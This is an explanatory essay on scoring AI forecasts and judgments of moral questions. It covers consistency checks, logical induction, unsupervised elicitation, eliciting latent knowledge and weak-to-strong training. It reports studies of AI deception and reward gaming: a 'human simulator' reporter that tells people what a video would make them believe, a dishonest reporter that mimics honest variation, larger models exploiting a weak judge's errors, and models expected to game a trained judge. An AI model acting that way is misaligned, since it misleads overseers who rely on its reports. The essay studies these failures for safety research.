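Accuracy improved in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20, and mid-sized models tended to gain the most. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, did worse after the arguments in eight of their ten comparisons.

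The gains are hard to attribute because the baseline is the model's first judgment, made in a single attempt, while its last judgment may come after nine arguments and nine chances to reconsider. Testing whether the trader matters would require comparing market making with a model that reconsidered its own answer as many times without a trader. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they give no breakdown and mention that debate produced larger gains in some configurations.

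The experiment leaves out the parts of Hubinger's proposal that are supposed to make the final opinion informative. It has no human judge, and the market maker gives its own opinion instead of predicting someone else's. Neither role receives a reward, so the trader doesn't learn which arguments work, and the market maker doesn't learn to anticipate them. Gho and colleagues assume that both act in good faith and say they haven't tested deceptive arguments.

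The TruthfulQA gains give some support to the idea that a model's opinion can improve after it has been given arguments against that opinion, because facts determine the right answers on TruthfulQA. On the moral questions, the answers that count as right are judgments people have already made, so higher accuracy on Scruples means closer agreement with what people currently think about everyday dilemmas.

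## Scoring forecasts by their consistency

A developer who has no outcome, panel or judge can still check whether a model's forecasts are consistent. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, the developer knows before anybody votes that it has made a mistake. The same check works for questions that nobody will ever settle. If a model gives a 70% chance that idealized agreement would support a claim and a 50% chance that it wouldn't, at least one of these forecasts is wrong, whatever people would agree on.

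### Four checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten checks. Four of them are below, with F(P) standing for the model's forecast for P:

- Negation: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- Consequence: if P implies Q, then F(P) ≤ F(Q). For example, humanity can't be more likely to die out by 2100 than by 2200.
- Conditional: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q). A model that gives governments a 40% chance of adopting a treaty, and humanity a 90% chance of surviving to 2200 if they do, should give a 36% chance to both.
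- Expected evidence: F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)).

The last check requires a forecast to equal the probability-weighted average of what it would become if the forecaster learned whether Q is true. The martingale property uses the same arithmetic. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that fish feel pain much as mammals do. It gives a 60% chance that idealized agreement would condemn fish farming if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. Its overall forecast that idealized agreement would condemn fish farming should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 49%. If that forecast is 39% instead, the model's forecasts are inconsistent.

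The check doesn't show which forecast is wrong. The model could satisfy the formula either by raising the 39% to 49% or by lowering the 60% to 47.5%.

The developer has to ask the model each question separately, because with its earlier answers in context the model could calculate the last answer from them. Scoring consistency doesn't require waiting for any condition to occur, unlike scoring conditional forecasts on outcomes.

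### Measuring the misfit

Paleka and colleagues compare different kinds of mistake by imagining a trader who bets against the model. The trader replaces the model's probabilities with his own and earns his log score minus the model's. The paper measures a mistake by the largest profit the trader can guarantee through arbitrage, a set of bets that profits whatever happens.

For the negation check, let a be the forecast for a claim and b the forecast for its negation. The guaranteed profit is

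−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, and the profit is about 0.01. The trader earns this by lowering the first forecast to 0.45 and the second to 0.55. If the claim is true, he loses 0.106 on the first and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is false, he gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

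Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation give about that much. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give only 0.0001, so the measure mostly ignores the small differences that appear when a model answers the same question twice. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is as far from 1 as the sum of 0.5 and 0.6, but they give a profit of 0.057.

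A large profit proves that another set of forecasts was certain to do better, but forecasts with a profit of zero can still be very inaccurate. Suppose a claim is true. A model that gave it 1% and its negation 99% is perfectly consistent, but its two log scores add up to −9.2. An inconsistent model that gave them 50% and 60% gets a better total of −1.6.

### Consistency and accuracy in the models of 2024

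Consistent models might still tend to be accurate. To find out, Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-4o combined the questions into related sets. It also scored how relevant they were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice production.

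The 15 forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models, with different instructions. Paleka and colleagues left out any that scored worse than always forecasting 50%. The table shows how strongly inconsistency, by the arbitrage measure, correlated with Brier score, where higher scores are worse. A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicted the other perfectly.

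| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions. On the news questions, forecasters that scored worse on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate, but there were so few forecasters that this could be chance.

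Paleka and colleagues caution that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, not far below those for all ten consistency checks together.

One possible reason for the conditional check's success is that a model can't pass it by hedging. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, consequence and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, which requires P(A and B) to equal P(A) × P(B given A), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. The trader's profit is then 0.07.

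Even the reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks. Later models may well do better, and Paleka and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the same correlations between consistency and accuracy will hold for those models. They also published 3,000 checks on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. A developer can measure a model's consistency on these today, but nobody will know how well it predicts the model's accuracy until the questions resolve.

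### Correcting the forecasts

The correlations don't show what would happen if a developer made a model more consistent. Paleka and colleagues tested this without any training by replacing the model's probabilities with the trader's, which are always consistent with each other. For the negation check, for example, their program asks the model about a claim and its negation, calculates the trader's probabilities for both, and reports the one for the claim.

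One round of correction doesn't remove all the inconsistency. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. Correcting each forecast against the next gives about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the correction up to four times. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions. Lower is better in every column.

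| Correction, after four rounds | Targeted check, before and after | Conditional check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the check it targeted. But the negation correction doubled violations of the conditional check, which was the best guide to accuracy, and made the forecasts less accurate. The rewording and expected-evidence corrections made them somewhat more accurate. Correcting for negation and rewording together worsened the Brier score, raising it to 0.202.

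Correcting a forecast to pass one consistency check can make it fail another. In a made-up example, a model gives 40% to the treaty, 90% to survival given the treaty, and 36% to both, which is consistent because 90% of 40% is 36%. Asked whether at least one of the two will fail to happen, it gives 44% instead of 64%. The negation correction uses this wrong answer and raises the forecast for both from 36% to 46%. If the other two forecasts stay the same, the conditional check now fails.

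The gain from the expected evidence check may have little to do with consistency. The check requires asking the model about a related event, and thinking about related events is useful in itself. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing the correction with a model that simply considers the same related questions before it answers. Cost also limited what they could try. Correcting for all ten checks takes 49 language model calls per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

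Training would optimize for passing the checks more strongly than these corrections did. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. They suggest drawing the checks at random, or having a second model look for checks that the first will fail. Either method would catch a model that always says 50%, but not one that treats every basic claim as an independent coin toss, giving 50% to each, 25% to any two together, and 50% to one given another. Those forecasts are useless but consistent, so they would pass every check.

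### Betting on statements that nobody settles

Ten checks cover only a few of the ways probabilities can be inconsistent. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider a forecaster that has to withstand every practical betting strategy for ever. Their algorithm gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and keeps revising these probabilities.

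*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction as a market in which each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm that sets the prices is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader makes unlimited profits over time while risking only limited losses. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. They may make some money, so the algorithm can make some mistakes, but it can't keep making a kind of mistake that such a program could exploit.

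Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm meeting this requirement learns to predict which statements are true, often long before it could work out whether they are. Where the answers look random, it learns to give probabilities that match how often such statements are true, such as 10% for a distant digit of pi being a 7.

Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, but traders can still influence their prices. If a share in such a statement costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents. Together they are worth $1 whichever statement is true. If this opportunity persisted, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the two prices must eventually add up to about $1. The same reasoning applies when a statement is priced higher than something it implies.

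Traders can't determine whether a statement that will never be proved or disproved should be priced at 30 cents and its negation at 70, or the reverse. A trader who thinks 30 cents is too low can buy shares, but he will never be proved right. Either pair of prices is acceptable if the other prices in the market are consistent with it.

For statements that can be proved, the proofs serve as outcomes and make the prices accurate. Moral claims have no stream of proofs, so the prices in a market on them could become perfectly consistent and still settle at almost any values.

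### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Many different sets of answers can be logically consistent, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing. Researchers have tried to elicit what it learned by rewarding answers that agree with each other.

Contrast-consistent search, an early method introduced by Burns and colleagues in 2022, uses little more than the negation check. It trains a small program to read the model's internal activity and give a probability to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and one should be near zero so that the program can't answer 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few patterns inside a model other than the truth would meet both conditions.

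Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can produce a perfect consistency score. The "yes" version gets a probability of 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the "no" version gets the opposite. The score is perfect because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

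Farquhar and colleagues then tested such methods in practice. They gave a model film reviews and tried to recover whether each one was positive. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the trained programs identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the text mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the methods detected her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

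A newer method does much better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a large set of claims as true or false, and give each set of labels the score

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search begins with a few random labels. It adds or changes one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score, and the model then trains on the result.

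A model trained on its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on the true labels. On school mathematics, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. The method also outperformed human annotators at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, with about 80% accuracy against their 60%. A developer who distrusts a human panel's judgments on ethics would hope for a similar result there.

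Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the success comes from the first part of the score, which measures how well the model can guess each label from the others. Removing the penalty for contradictions made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. The penalty was essential, however, on a task about which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, because without it the model nearly always gave every item the same label.

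That part depends on which patterns the model already tends to use. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. Nothing available to the model indicated this rule, and the model did no better than chance.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint probability, which is the probability the model gives to the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The theory holds that the missing supervision comes from the text the model learned from. Choosing the most coherent answers succeeds when the model's starting probabilities approximate well whatever produces the right answers.

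Rewarding a model for coherence may reinforce mistakes in the human writing it learned from. Suppose a model is asked whether the way we farm hens, pigs and fish is a grave wrong. From human writing, it has learned to give a 70% probability to yes for hens, and 90% to yes for pigs if the answer for hens is yes. If both answers are yes, it gives only 30% to yes for fish. The answers yes, yes and no then have a joint probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.44, while three yeses have 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.19. A reward for coherence therefore favours making an exception for fish, because many of the people who wrote the text made one.

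Qiu and colleagues compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by revising their principles and their judgments about cases until the two no longer conflict. One might picture idealized agreement in much the same way, and in both cases it is unclear whether people who start from different judgments would converge.

### What the methods find on harder questions

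Many of the successes came from test sets where the truth was the most obvious pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built test sets where another pattern was more obvious. They ran several methods on Llama 3.1 models, including one related to Wen and colleagues' search that uses less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

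One set contained political statements that fact-checkers had judged true or false. Nearly all the methods sorted these statements by political leaning instead of by truth. In another set, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the text said that somebody agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Adding punctuation marks or changing the tense did less harm, presumably because the model attends to them less.

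Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with typically liberal or conservative claims about how things ought to be. They wanted high confidence on the mathematics and middling confidence on the political claims. Some methods distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, but all of them were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. A developer who used such a method on moral questions would get confident answers with no sign that the model had less basis for them.

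Two remedies helped only sometimes. One was to combine many different patterns found in the same model, in the hope that the truth would be among them. The other was to add some easy questions with known answers. Canavan and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and the truth may be more obvious in stronger ones. They warn that failures may go unnoticed, since people will use these methods mainly where they can't check the results.

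### Coherent answers that disagree

Checking forecasts for consistency can sometimes expose a prejudice. The model gave 39% to the claim about fish farming, although its other forecasts implied 49%. The gap may reflect an exception for fish that the model's own principles don't support. People often argue about ethics by pointing out that someone's view of one case doesn't fit their general beliefs.

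But a model can also hold the prejudice consistently. Compare two sets of forecasts:

| Forecast | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain much as mammals do | 90% | 40% |
| Idealized agreement condemns fish farming, if they do | 98% | 90% |
| Idealized agreement condemns fish farming, if they don't | 18% | 5% |
| Idealized agreement condemns fish farming | 90% | 39% |

Both models pass the expected-evidence check exactly, and no trader can make a sure profit from either. A developer who trained on consistency alone would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

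The question writer also has to decide which claims are related. A claim and its negation can't both be true as a matter of logic, but whether "it is wrong to make animals suffer for a small pleasure" implies anything about fish farming depends on what counts as suffering and as a small pleasure. A question writer who eats fish may not see an implication, and so wouldn't write a consistency check for it.

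Consistency becomes more useful when something else constrains some of the forecasts. Biologists may learn more about pain in fish, and scoring the models on those findings could move the second model's 40% towards the truth. If it rose to 80% and the other forecasts didn't change, the model would have to raise its 39% to 73% to stay consistent. Or it could keep the 39% by lowering the 90% to 47.5%, which would mean giving pain in fish less weight than before.

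## Testing whether a forecaster tracks the ideal or the auditor

A scoring rule determines which answer scores best, but not which model a developer ends up with, because two very different models can get the same score on every question the developer checks. A model that gives 39% to the claim about fish farming may have estimated the outcome of idealized agreement, or how philosophers who eat fish would vote.

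### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the example of an AI system that guards a diamond to explain the problem. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions would swap the diamond for a fake. The video would still look fine, but the system could predict it correctly only by taking the swap into account.

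The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They add a part called the reporter, which can draw on everything the system has worked out, and train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. A "direct translator" reports where the system's own calculations place the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training contains no such cases. If people do mislabel a case, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

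Forecasters can differ in the same way. An imitator is a model that predicts the auditors' verdict, and a tracker is a model that gives its best estimate of idealized agreement. Both score about the same on claims that the auditors judge correctly.

In the vault example, the system had to represent the swap to predict the video, so an honest reporter had something to report. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose plain facts like this one and set philosophically difficult questions aside. But a model can predict a panel's votes without working out what idealized agreement would be, so it may contain no better answer than the one it gives.

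### Why more of the same audits don't help

Testing forecasters against more one-week panels can't favour one that tracks the ideal over one that imitates the auditor. The two do about equally well when a panel's verdict is right, and the one that tracks the ideal does worse when the verdict is wrong in a predictable way.

Correct data can fail to correct a mistake if it doesn't bear on that mistake. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) examined 19 training runs, selected because the model had settled on the wrong ranking of two items. Adding up to ten random true observations did not fix the ranking in any of them. Fixing it required evidence that directly challenged the mistake.

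Better audits help, up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having the vault's operator write the labels. She knows which trick she used, while someone watching the video might miss it, so a reporter that predicts the viewer's answers would now lose points. But a reporter that predicts the answers of an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still lose no points. Giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding has the same result. The reporter can learn to predict the answers of the best-informed person this process produces, and it will still be wrong about any trick that relies on something she doesn't understand.

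Another approach is to reward some other property that honest answers should have, such as varying between cases that look alike on video but differ in facts the camera doesn't show. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a dishonest reporter uses those hidden facts as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary as much as honest ones would.

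So no known test proves that a model is a tracker. There are four, however, that can expose an imitator of a particular audit.

### Hold back a stronger audit

The developer trains the model on verdicts from one-week panels, then convenes year-long panels on claims held out of training. Suppose that on 100 of these claims, one-week panels say yes to 70 and year-long panels say yes to 40. If the model's forecasts average 0.68, they nearly match the one-week panels. If they average 0.45, they have moved 25 of the 30 points towards the year-long panels, although the model was never trained on a year-long panel's verdict.

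The average can mislead, as three hypothetical models show. The Skeptic in the table has learned that the weak panel answers yes too often, but not which of its yes answers are wrong.

| Weak verdict, strong verdict | Claims | Imitator | Tracker | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 35 | 92% | 90% | 60% |
| Yes, no | 35 | 92% | 20% | 60% |
| No, yes | 5 | 12% | 70% | 10% |
| No, no | 25 | 12% | 12% | 10% |
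| Average forecast | 100 | 68% | 45% | 45% |

The Tracker and the Skeptic have the same average. But among the claims the weak panel endorsed, the Tracker gives much lower probabilities to those the strong panel rejected, while the Skeptic doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Scored against the strong verdicts, the Imitator has a Brier score of 0.34, the Tracker 0.03 and the Skeptic 0.23. Answering 40% to every claim would score 0.24, so the Skeptic has learned almost nothing useful. The developer should therefore look at the claims on which the two audits disagree.

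The table also shows why it is hard to train a tracker. The Imitator scores 0.01 against the weak verdicts and the Tracker scores 0.26, so training on claims like these would turn the Tracker into the Imitator. Both score about 0.01 on the 60 claims where the audits agree, so a developer who could train only on claims the weak panel gets right would at least not penalize the Tracker.

Training a method on correct answers in one domain doesn't guarantee that it will track truth in another. Canavan and colleagues trained one of their methods on correct answers about which of two numbers is larger, but it still sorted political statements more by leaning than by truth.

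If the year-long panels also consist of people who eat fish, the test won't reveal that prejudice. The test also loses its value if the developer tries many models and keeps whichever does best on it, because the strong verdicts have then become part of the training signal. The developer would need new strong verdicts to test the model again.

At $1.1 million a panel, 100 strong audits cost $110 million. If he only has to choose between two models, he can audit claims on which they disagree, and ten of those audits would probably be enough to tell the Imitator from the Tracker.

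### Plant a known error

The developer can also add a deliberate mistake to the training verdicts. He picks a subject on which he is sure of the answer, such as whether the welfare of left-handed people matters as much as everybody else's, and reverses the panel's verdicts on a few hundred claims about it. He trains one copy of the model on the altered verdicts and another on the original verdicts, then asks both about new claims on the same subject. If the copy trained on the original verdicts gives these claims a probability of 97% and the other copy gives them 10%, the training passes on errors of this kind.

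The error has to be consistent. If only a random fifth of the verdicts were reversed, a perfect imitator would lower its forecasts to about 80%, which would be hard to tell from ordinary caution.

Models also seem to resist random errors better than consistent ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how a model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that his error-making program could have written. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%. The largest model in this experiment gave it 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they all followed one false rule.

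The pattern has exceptions. The smaller models did not favor correct answers even when the competing errors were random, and in another experiment, the largest model answered correctly 56% of the time when the errors followed a different false rule. These models were tiny by current standards and learned mathematics from text, without any scores. Still, a panel's shared prejudice is closer to a consistent rule than to random noise.

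Larger models have outperformed the smaller models that taught them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The larger model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. One proposed explanation is that researchers stop training before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. If so, training for longer may remove the benefit.

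*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically for linear regression, a simple method of fitting data. The student filters out some of the noise in the teacher's answers, but whatever the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits what the student can learn from it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because a teacher's value depends on which of its errors reach the student. A developer might therefore do better with a careless panel than with a careful panel that has one firm prejudice.

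Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied two stages of training. They first trained larger models on smaller models' answers to mathematics problems, database tasks and everyday instructions. The larger models outperformed the smaller ones but copied some of their errors, and they performed far worse than when trained on correct answers.

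In the second stage, Ye and colleagues had a small model choose the better of two answers, and trained the larger model to produce the kind of answer the small model chose. This improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. The same training helped when the judge always chose correctly. They suspect that the larger model learned to exploit the small model's mistakes. Keeping the larger model close to its starting point prevented this, but also stopped it from unlearning the errors of the first stage. They got better results by using the small model's choices to replace bad answers in the training data and then training again. An experiment with people who wrote and compared answers under time pressure gave similar results.

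A model that resists a planted error may still learn a real one. Its training text often treats left-handed people as equals, which gives it good reason to disregard the false verdicts, but much of the text about fish agrees with the panel. The developer would learn more from planting an error that the training text doesn't contradict. However, he has to know that it is an error, and the errors he is surest about tend to be on the topics that the text covers most. Errors about obscure technical facts that he can look up are a reasonable compromise.

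### Change the named auditor

Suppose the developer asks about idealized agreement with the claim about fish farming and mentions who will check the answer. In one version of the question he says a panel of fish farmers will check, and in another a panel of vegetarians. Idealized agreement is the same in both, so a tracker should give the same forecast. An imitator might say 10% for the fish farmers and 85% for the vegetarians.

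If one kind of panel gave all the verdicts in training, a forecast that stays the same when the auditor's name changes proves little. The model had no reason to pay attention to the name in training, so even a model that imitates the auditor would ignore it. A forecast that changes doesn't prove imitation either, because the model may take the name as a hint about what the question means.

Some researchers have tried to use a model's sensitivity to the auditor. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model during training how its evaluator is flawed. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any it has encountered and see whether its answers improve.

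In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on slanted political writing, labelled with one of four viewpoints from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it for writing with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An AI grader compared its responses to requests from opposite political sides and rated them even-handed 64.8% of the time. The figure was 49.8% when the model was trained without labels and 49.4% when the labels were randomly shuffled. The original model scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the labels recovered a little less than half of the loss. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training texts, and the researchers treat the result as no more than an indication.

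In the second experiment, the model had to say whether a user's proposed answer to a sum such as 3 + 5 was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one. The model also saw a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which corresponded to s. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a label for an evaluator that couldn't be swayed at all. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. This average covers nine training runs, and the model learned to use the label in six of them.

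This is some evidence that a model can apply a stricter standard than any it was trained on. But whenever s was below 1, honesty earned more reward, so training had already shown the model what a strict evaluator wants. Nobody can show a model sample verdicts from idealized agreement. If a developer names "people who have reflected for a century" as the auditor, the model has to guess how their verdicts would differ from the panel's, and it may base that guess on what people have written about moral progress.

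### Ask two questions

The simplest test is to ask the model for both the probability that this panel will endorse the claim and the probability that better-informed people would. For the claim about fish farming, a good answer might be 39% and 90%. A model that gives such a pair can at least represent the difference between the panel and the ideal. If a model always gives the same number for both, it may trust the panel completely, or it may not have understood that the questions differ.

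This test scores only the first forecast, so the second can be anything that sounds thoughtful. For example, a model might notice that people's concern for animals has grown over time and add 20 points to every claim about animals. To check for this, the developer needs some strong audits. In the example with 100 claims, the strong panel rejected 35 of the 70 claims that the weak panel had endorsed. If the model's two forecasts are far apart on those 35 and close together on the other 35, the second forecast contains information about the strong panel. The model may still be imitating the strong panel, the same difficulty that Christiano and colleagues found with better-informed labels.

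A developer might also look for the better-informed forecast in the model's internal activity rather than in its answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained simple programs to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. Even when Bob's name was present, the best program recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than its training questions.

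So a model can still represent the truth while reproducing an auditor's errors. The models in this experiment, though, had to represent the truth to answer all the questions that didn't mention Bob. A model that has only predicted one panel doesn't have to, and the developer has no correct answers about ethics for training the program that reads the model's activity.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

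One 2026 study trained a model on the opinions of experts in philosophy and similar fields. It used *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Experts rated how central each critique's target was to the text, how strong, correct and clear the critique was, and how good it was overall.

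In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model, to predict the overall rating. The model reads a text and a critique and immediately assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by probability. Training rewards it for putting probability near the expert's rating, so small errors are penalized less than large ones. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and measured how badly the model ordered pairs of critiques of the same text.

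The trained judge did better than the original model on all five test sets and closed about half the gap to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It could probably have improved further with more training. On one test set, its error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve.

Most of the gain came from recognizing bad critiques, especially those by language models. In one test set, the expert rated 58 of the model-written critiques 0.1 or lower out of 1. The untrained model rated 29% of these at least 0.9, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques by people. After training, it rated no bad critique of either kind that highly.

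The judge might have achieved this by learning to distrust a fluent, confident style. To find out, the researchers reworded the critiques and had the judge rate them again. The ratings barely changed, and the improvement over the untrained model remained. The results were less clear for critiques translated into Mandarin, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. Longer training on one of the sets greatly reduced the error in Mandarin too.

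The rewording check shows that the judge doesn't depend on particular phrases, but a preference for a certain kind of argument, including one learned from the expert, would survive any rewording. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the same collection to test other models, describes each critique as having a score from "a reference human rater". If that rater undervalues arguments that appeal to intuition, a judge that does the same will have lower error. A judge could therefore achieve low error on new critiques either by recognizing good reasoning or by learning the expert's taste.

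A stronger audit could help distinguish a judge that tracks the ideal from one that tracks the auditor. A few experts could spend a week on each of 50 critiques, discuss them, and rate them again. Where their ratings differed from the original ones, the developer could check which the judge was closer to.

The researchers want to use such judges to train other models, and they expect those models to find ways to get high ratings without reasoning well. So far, the judge has rated only critiques that weren't written to exploit it.

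### Can graders improve in stages?

People disagree about whether such judges could eventually lead to good philosophy. In the guest post for Forethought described earlier, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Most readers of the philosopher Derek Parfit can see that his work is very good, though few could have written it. Human philosophers could therefore grade AI systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are. Those systems could grade the next generation, and so on, in what the post calls an escalating ladder.

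The graders would score the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion. Developers could build several ladders and trust the conclusions that the ladders converged on. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this may fail. The best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, or graders at some level might no longer be able to recognize better work.

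Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He thinks problems of this kind probably require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. The breakthrough would have to identify the right way to reflect on values, and be convincing enough for everyone to accept it.

The history of philosophy is one reason for this pessimism. People who started out confused have come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they took. Analytic, continental and non-Western philosophers, for example, have all found their own traditions convincing. So training a model to produce what its graders find plausible gives little assurance that its output is true. It would be better to train the model some other way, have independent grounds for expecting it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to catch mistakes.

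Nobody can avoid relying on plausibility. A person who thinks about ethics by herself keeps the ideas that seem right to her, and a developer who trains for consistency selects for one form of plausibility. But it matters how hard anyone searches for plausible ideas. Suppose there are ten sound arguments about some question, all convincing, and 2% of unsound arguments are convincing too. If a model produces the ten sound arguments and 990 unsound ones, about a third of the convincing arguments are sound. If it produces 99,990 unsound ones, the share falls to 0.5%, because the graders are as good as before but have had many more chances to make a mistake.

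The study of the judge has evidence for both sides. The untrained model often mistook bad critiques for excellent ones, which is the error one would fear from a grader on the ladder. A few hundred expert ratings corrected much of this. But those experts were better judges than the model they corrected, whereas graders on the ladder must assess reasoning better than their own.

A ladder also has to work at every generation of graders. If each generation has a 90% chance of promoting better reasoners and a 10% chance of promoting merely more persuasive ones, the chance that seven generations in a row promote better reasoners is 48%. Comparing several ladders would catch some failures if the ladders started from graders who disagreed. If ladders that began with analytic, continental and Buddhist philosophers reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence for it than agreement among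 three ladders that began in the same department. All three traditions could still share a prejudice.

A commenter on the Forethought site suggests also checking whether the basic norms an AI system follows in philosophy seem plausible in themselves. This might expose a system that reasons badly but has happened to give good answers so far. The check relies on people's sense of what is plausible.

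A developer could test the lower levels now by training a judge on first-year students' ratings, using it to train a second judge, and holding back experienced philosophers' ratings for comparison. If the second judge agreed with the philosophers more than the students did, recognition would have exceeded ability at that level. The developer couldn't run this test at the highest level, because there would be no better philosophers whose ratings could be held back.
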